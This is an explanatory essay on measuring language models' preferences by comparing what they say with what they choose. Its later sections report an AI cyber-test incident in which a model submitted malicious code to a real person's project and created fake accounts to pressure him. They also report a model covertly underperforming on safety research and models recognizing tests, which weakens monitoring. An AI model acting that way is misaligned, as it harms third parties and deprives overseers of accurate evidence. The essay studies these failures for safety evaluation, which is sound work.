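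Further choices can help decide between these explanations. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues studied a company that, for a time, set no default and required new employees to say within a month whether they wanted to join its savings plan. Enrollment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up on their own initiative. We would expect this if many people who fail to enroll want to save but never get around to it.

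Agreement between what people say and what they do is weaker evidence of what they want when one mistake could explain both. If someone had asked Romeo at the tomb what he wanted, he would have said that he wanted to die, and he did kill himself, because he wrongly believed that Juliet was dead. They would also have had to ask whether he thought Juliet was alive to discover that he would rather elope.

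## What language models say they prefer and what they choose

Researchers can study a language model's preferences the way economists study people's, by asking what it prefers and observing what it chooses. They can also reset the model before each question so that one answer does not influence the next. But the results depend heavily on how they ask and whether the model treats a test differently from ordinary work.

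### General principles and concrete scenarios

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions about pairs of competing principles, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. For each question they also wrote several scenarios in which the same principles conflict, such as an autonomous car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves and hits someone else. They asked the model each general question in ten wordings. Its stated preference was the share of answers that endorsed a principle, and its revealed preference was the share of scenarios in which it chose the matching option.

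The gap is the difference between these shares. A model that endorses a principle in 9 of 10 wordings but follows it in 6 of 11 scenarios has a gap of about 0.35. The average gap was 0.371 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. For GPT-4.1, it ranged from 0.203 on questions about equality and fairness to 0.617 on questions about returning favors and trust. Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison because it stayed neutral on about 84 percent of the general questions, though it did make choices in the scenarios.

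Some of these gaps may not be inconsistencies. Asked a general question, GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five. It also swerved to hit one person instead of five, but it would not swerve to hit two. Gu and colleagues count this refusal as a departure from its principle. It could also reflect a consistent view that saving five people justifies one death but not two, since the general question did not mention two deaths.

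In another example, GPT-4.1 agreed that people put looks before money when choosing a partner. It chose the more attractive of two women when told that it was Peter, but the better-paid of two men when told that it was Kate, with the same looks and income as Peter. Only the names and genders had changed. The first question was about people in general, so the model's answer hardly counts as its own preference. Its explanation for Kate's choice is more revealing, because it cited compatibility and never mentioned gender, the factor that had changed the choice.

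Gu and colleagues also compare the shares with a measure called KL divergence. If p is the stated share and q is the share in the scenarios, it equals

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The average KL divergence was 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini. The researchers conclude that context changes GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more, but they calculated both figures from the models' answers alone. KL divergence also gives more weight to a shift when the stated answers were nearly unanimous. A 40-point fall from 95 to 55 percent scores 0.69, while the same fall from 70 to 30 percent scores 0.34. GPT-4.1's higher average may therefore mean only that its stated answers were more one-sided.

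### Allowing neutral answers

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model can stay neutral. They studied 24 models and 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. Each model compared the values in pairs to produce a stated ranking, then chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas to produce a revealed ranking. Some protocols required a choice, while others also allowed the model to answer "depends" or "equal preference." They left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

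They measured agreement between the rankings with Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n³ − n),

where n is the number of values, here 16, and d is the difference between a value's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1.

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Agreement between the rankings | Correlation of agreement with capability, 16 models |
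|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

For Llama, the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 means that a value's typical distance between the two rankings fell from about 5.8 places to 3.6, although the model itself had not changed. We would expect this improvement if a model's forced choices between values it barely distinguishes are mostly noise. But allowing neutral answers also leaves fewer preferences to compare. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, and the models were neutral in 48.2 to 100 percent of the stated comparisons. If each pair was compared once, even the model that was neutral least often would have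 ranked the values from only about 62 pairs.

Some models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, which left too few choices to produce a reliable ranking, so the low correlations in the last row don't show that models act against their stated values. A neutral answer may mean that a model has no preference, needs more details, or learned in training to avoid taking sides, as Gu and colleagues suspect of Claude.

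Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions and repeated the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring its choices closer to the ranking, and in Claude models it moved them further away. The stated ranking may have little to do with how a model chooses, or 16 ranked values may be too many to apply to one dilemma. An earlier study by Andy Liu and colleagues supports the second explanation. Similar instructions improved agreement by about 23 percent with three values, but only about 4 percent with six.

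### Doing the chosen task

In both studies the choices were hypothetical, since no car swerved and nobody went on a date. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. They estimated a score β for each task from

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₁ − β₂ + α,

where P is the probability of choosing the first task and α measures any habit of favoring whichever option comes first. Without α, such a habit could distort the scores. Between two equally attractive work tasks, the odds that Llama 3.3 70B would choose the first were 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues report scores in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. A task that is 600 points ahead of another wins about 97 percent of the time.

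The first experiment offered models a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40. Some tasks were tedious (sorting words, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals), and others were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). The models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when the creative task required as much text, so they were not simply trying to write less. The difference was larger in more capable models.

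In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The questions came from a set of 180 Quora questions in nine categories and 20 "leisure" questions, such as what is so special about fungi. To make the leisure questions, Wang and colleagues first let models write about any topic they chose, then had a model invent questions that would lead to similar texts. In nearly every model's choices, leisure questions ranked first, followed by requests to explain a concept and to solve a technical problem. All 20 models tended to avoid questions that called for ethical judgments and product recommendations. For a typical pair of models, the rankings of the ten categories had a correlation of 0.79.

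Using a larger set of 514 questions, Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of each feature of a question while holding 14 others constant.

| Feature of the question | Effect on its score, in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Very likely to have an unwelcome honest answer | −310 |
| High risk that an answer does harm | −120 |
| An answer could help a lot | +204 |
| Obscene | −463 |

They call the first effect covert sycophancy, because the models avoided telling users unpleasant truths. That name may overstate the result, since the models could avoid these questions only because they had another one to answer, and someone who would rather not give bad news does not necessarily flatter people. The question labels were also uncertain. Each model labeled the questions for itself, and effects calculated from these labels correlated at only 0.64 with effects calculated from the labels most models agreed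 on.

The models agreed less about work. In the third experiment, they chose between tasks from nine sectors of the economy. Professional, scientific and technical work tended to rank highest and real estate lowest, but the typical correlation between two models was 0.53, and some pairs were almost uncorrelated. The models also differed in how they used free time. When they could only write, they produced 400 essays, 336 of which another model labeled "contemplative." When they also had a computer terminal and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

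To measure coherence, Wang and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three. More capable models had fewer cycles on the Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles. When the researchers excluded models that strongly favored one position, the correlation was still −0.60, but for work tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. They argue that it does not matter why a model's choices are inconsistent. But a model that always picks the first option would have no preference between the tasks, and it would still produce cycles as often as random choice does, because the order of the tasks was random.

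Having to do the chosen task makes these choices more like a person's choice of job. But it gives a model a reason to choose carefully only if the model cares which task it does, which is what the experiment was meant to find out. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose, so their results are direct evidence on the dispositional account of values. A goal should also affect what a model does in other situations. The leisure questions are some evidence of this, since they came from what models wrote freely and models also preferred them in forced choices. But Wang and colleagues mention a 2026 study in which Zhou and Ackerman tried to get models to work harder by using their preferences and found no reliable effect.

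### Describing a policy learned from examples

The models in these studies answered questions about values that people often discuss, so their training data contained many answers they could copy. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether a model could describe a habit that nobody had described to it. They fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always the riskier option, such as a gamble instead of a certain payment. None of the examples stated this policy. When the researchers asked the models about themselves, the models said they were bold and willing to take risks. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts another of the team's experiments, in which a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure."

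These descriptions are behavior, because each is the model's output on a particular question. But the question included none of the model's earlier choices, so the information must have come from its weights. The descriptions are therefore evidence that fine-tuning changed something that affects both what the model chooses and how it describes itself. They don't show what changed, or whether the model has anything like access to its own workings.

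A simpler mechanism that involves no self-examination might explain accurate self-descriptions. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced accurate self-descriptions with the smallest adapter of its type. The adapter adds a matrix uvᵀ to a weight matrix, so for an input x it changes the layer's output by (v·x)u, a multiple of the single vector u. A fixed steering vector reproduced nearly all of the effect. Fine-tuning might therefore push the model toward acting like a bold character, who both gambles and calls himself bold. The description would then be accurate because it has the same cause as the gambling.

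The ability was also domain-specific, with separate representations for different tasks. A model that describes its attitude to risk correctly may therefore be wrong about whether it flatters users. Betley and colleagues also found that their models could sometimes tell that they had a backdoor, but usually could not name its trigger when asked directly.

An observer can still learn something new from a model's self-reports. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Felix Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behavior better than other models did, even when the other models had been trained on records of that behavior. But training can also make self-reports inaccurate. The *AuditBench* models, for instance, had learned both to follow hidden habits and to deny them. An auditor therefore has to check a self-report against the model's choices before relying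 on it.

### An attack replayed

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 behaved in a cybersecurity test in ways that conflicted with what it said about such conduct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, had told the model to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. The model had access to the real internet, and its safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it exceeded the test's intended limits in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

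During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas." If it thought they were simulated, the attack might show only that it was mistaken about the facts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident offline. In a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that implied the people were simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test or that the internet was real.

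The researchers gave the model each version of the summary, then either let it continue its task, with a simulator providing the results of its actions, or asked it whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer yes more than half the time. But when it was allowed to continue its task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK," it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

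Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

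A simple factual mistake doesn't explain this well, because the clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers but not its conduct. However, the answers came from separate runs, so they don't show what the model was assuming while it attacked. Despite the clarifications, it reasoned in some attacking runs that its targets were simulated. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave many bad arguments that the maintainer was not. In 90 percent of these answers, it cited a file in the maintainer's project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the target must be part of the exercise.

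Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found, in any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that training favored models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. They describe their evidence for this cause as indirect, because they do not know how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, Mythos 5's conduct is evidence of how strongly it is disposed to finish tasks, and its separate answers about harm do not predict when it will stop.

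### Why a model did not attack

Järviniemi and colleagues also gave eight models 100 other simulated hacking challenges, in which a model might attack someone outside the exercise. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target, and the main reason given in the models' written reasoning when they did not go through with an attack.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
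|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but their written reasoning suggests that GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were removed and Opus 5.5 probably would not. The researchers had to rely on this reasoning, which may not reflect what drives the models' choices. They could test the prediction by making the attack easier.

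### When a model recognizes a test

The later Anthropic models in the table attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they considered much more often that they might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs, although it correctly identified the test's purpose 45 percent of the time when the researchers asked. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the later models are better behaved or better at recognizing tests.

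The trend has continued. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 300 test runs. If every run is informative, we can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than about 1 percent of the time. But if it suspects a test in 96 percent of the runs and always behaves well when it does, only 12 runs are informative. At the same confidence level, the model could then misbehave up to about 22 percent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test.

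This is close to the worst case, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may conclude that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless. But counting only the runs in which a model mentions a test could also understate the problem, because it might recognize a test without writing about it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch a model's misbehavior are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

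Recognizing a simulation can have the opposite effect. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, in which case its 32 percent attack rate overstates how often it would attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to count such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had also described real targets as simulated.

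### The same work under two descriptions

Researchers can sometimes separate a model's ability from its willingness by changing only the description of a task. OpenAI did this after its staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that, on matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16 percent when OpenAI described it as research to make models more capable.

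Neither figure would mean much alone, because a model that tries hard at very difficult tasks could also score 10 percent. But if the tasks are equally hard under both descriptions, difficulty can't explain the gap, and the model left undone more than a third of what it could otherwise have completed. The comparison also needs many tasks, because chance alone could easily produce a gap of 6 points with 50 independent tasks under each description, but would rarely produce one of more than 3 points with 1,000.

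A reviewer of a single piece of poor work would probably not notice such a gap, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. People searching for clear acts of sabotage could also easily overlook this kind of failure. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four earlier models would sabotage safety research while acting as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed cases, but two of the models often refused to take part, and when a model refuses openly, the user at least knows that the work has not been done.

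The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well under both descriptions, which helps rule out the possibility that the words "safety research" make any model misunderstand the tasks. Something about GPT-6 Astra therefore made the difference. Its drop in performance was associated with ethical doubts that it expressed, and some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would trouble a person too. OpenAI says that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right.

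A matched comparison shows that the description affects the model's work, but not why. GPT-6 Astra might object to what the research is for, or it might have learned to do less whenever a task resembles something forbidden. Researchers could use further pairs to help decide between these explanations, for example by describing a harmless task as safety research, or the same troubling task as capabilities research. If the model did worse only on the troubling tasks, an ethical objection would be more likely. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but did not find its exact cause.

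The replay of the cybersecurity incident used the same principle. Both kinds of run began from the same summary, so a lack of information could not explain why Mythos 5 called the attack harmful in one and carried it out in the other. Changing the summary then showed which kind of response the information affected. The original incident could not show this, because it had only one version of events and nobody had asked the model about harm.

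### How far the evidence can rule out misalignment

Companies have to decide whether a model is safe to use before researchers can make every useful comparison. In a risk report, Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where models pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low for its models. In October 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined this conclusion in a review of the report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings.

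METR agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. METR also thought, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

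A model that cannot do much harm can thus be low-risk even if nobody knows what it values. This argument for low risk weakens as models become more capable. To argue from the models' values instead, Anthropic would need evidence that they behave well when they could do serious harm and do not suspect a test. It can't safely collect that evidence by giving them real opportunities to do such harm.
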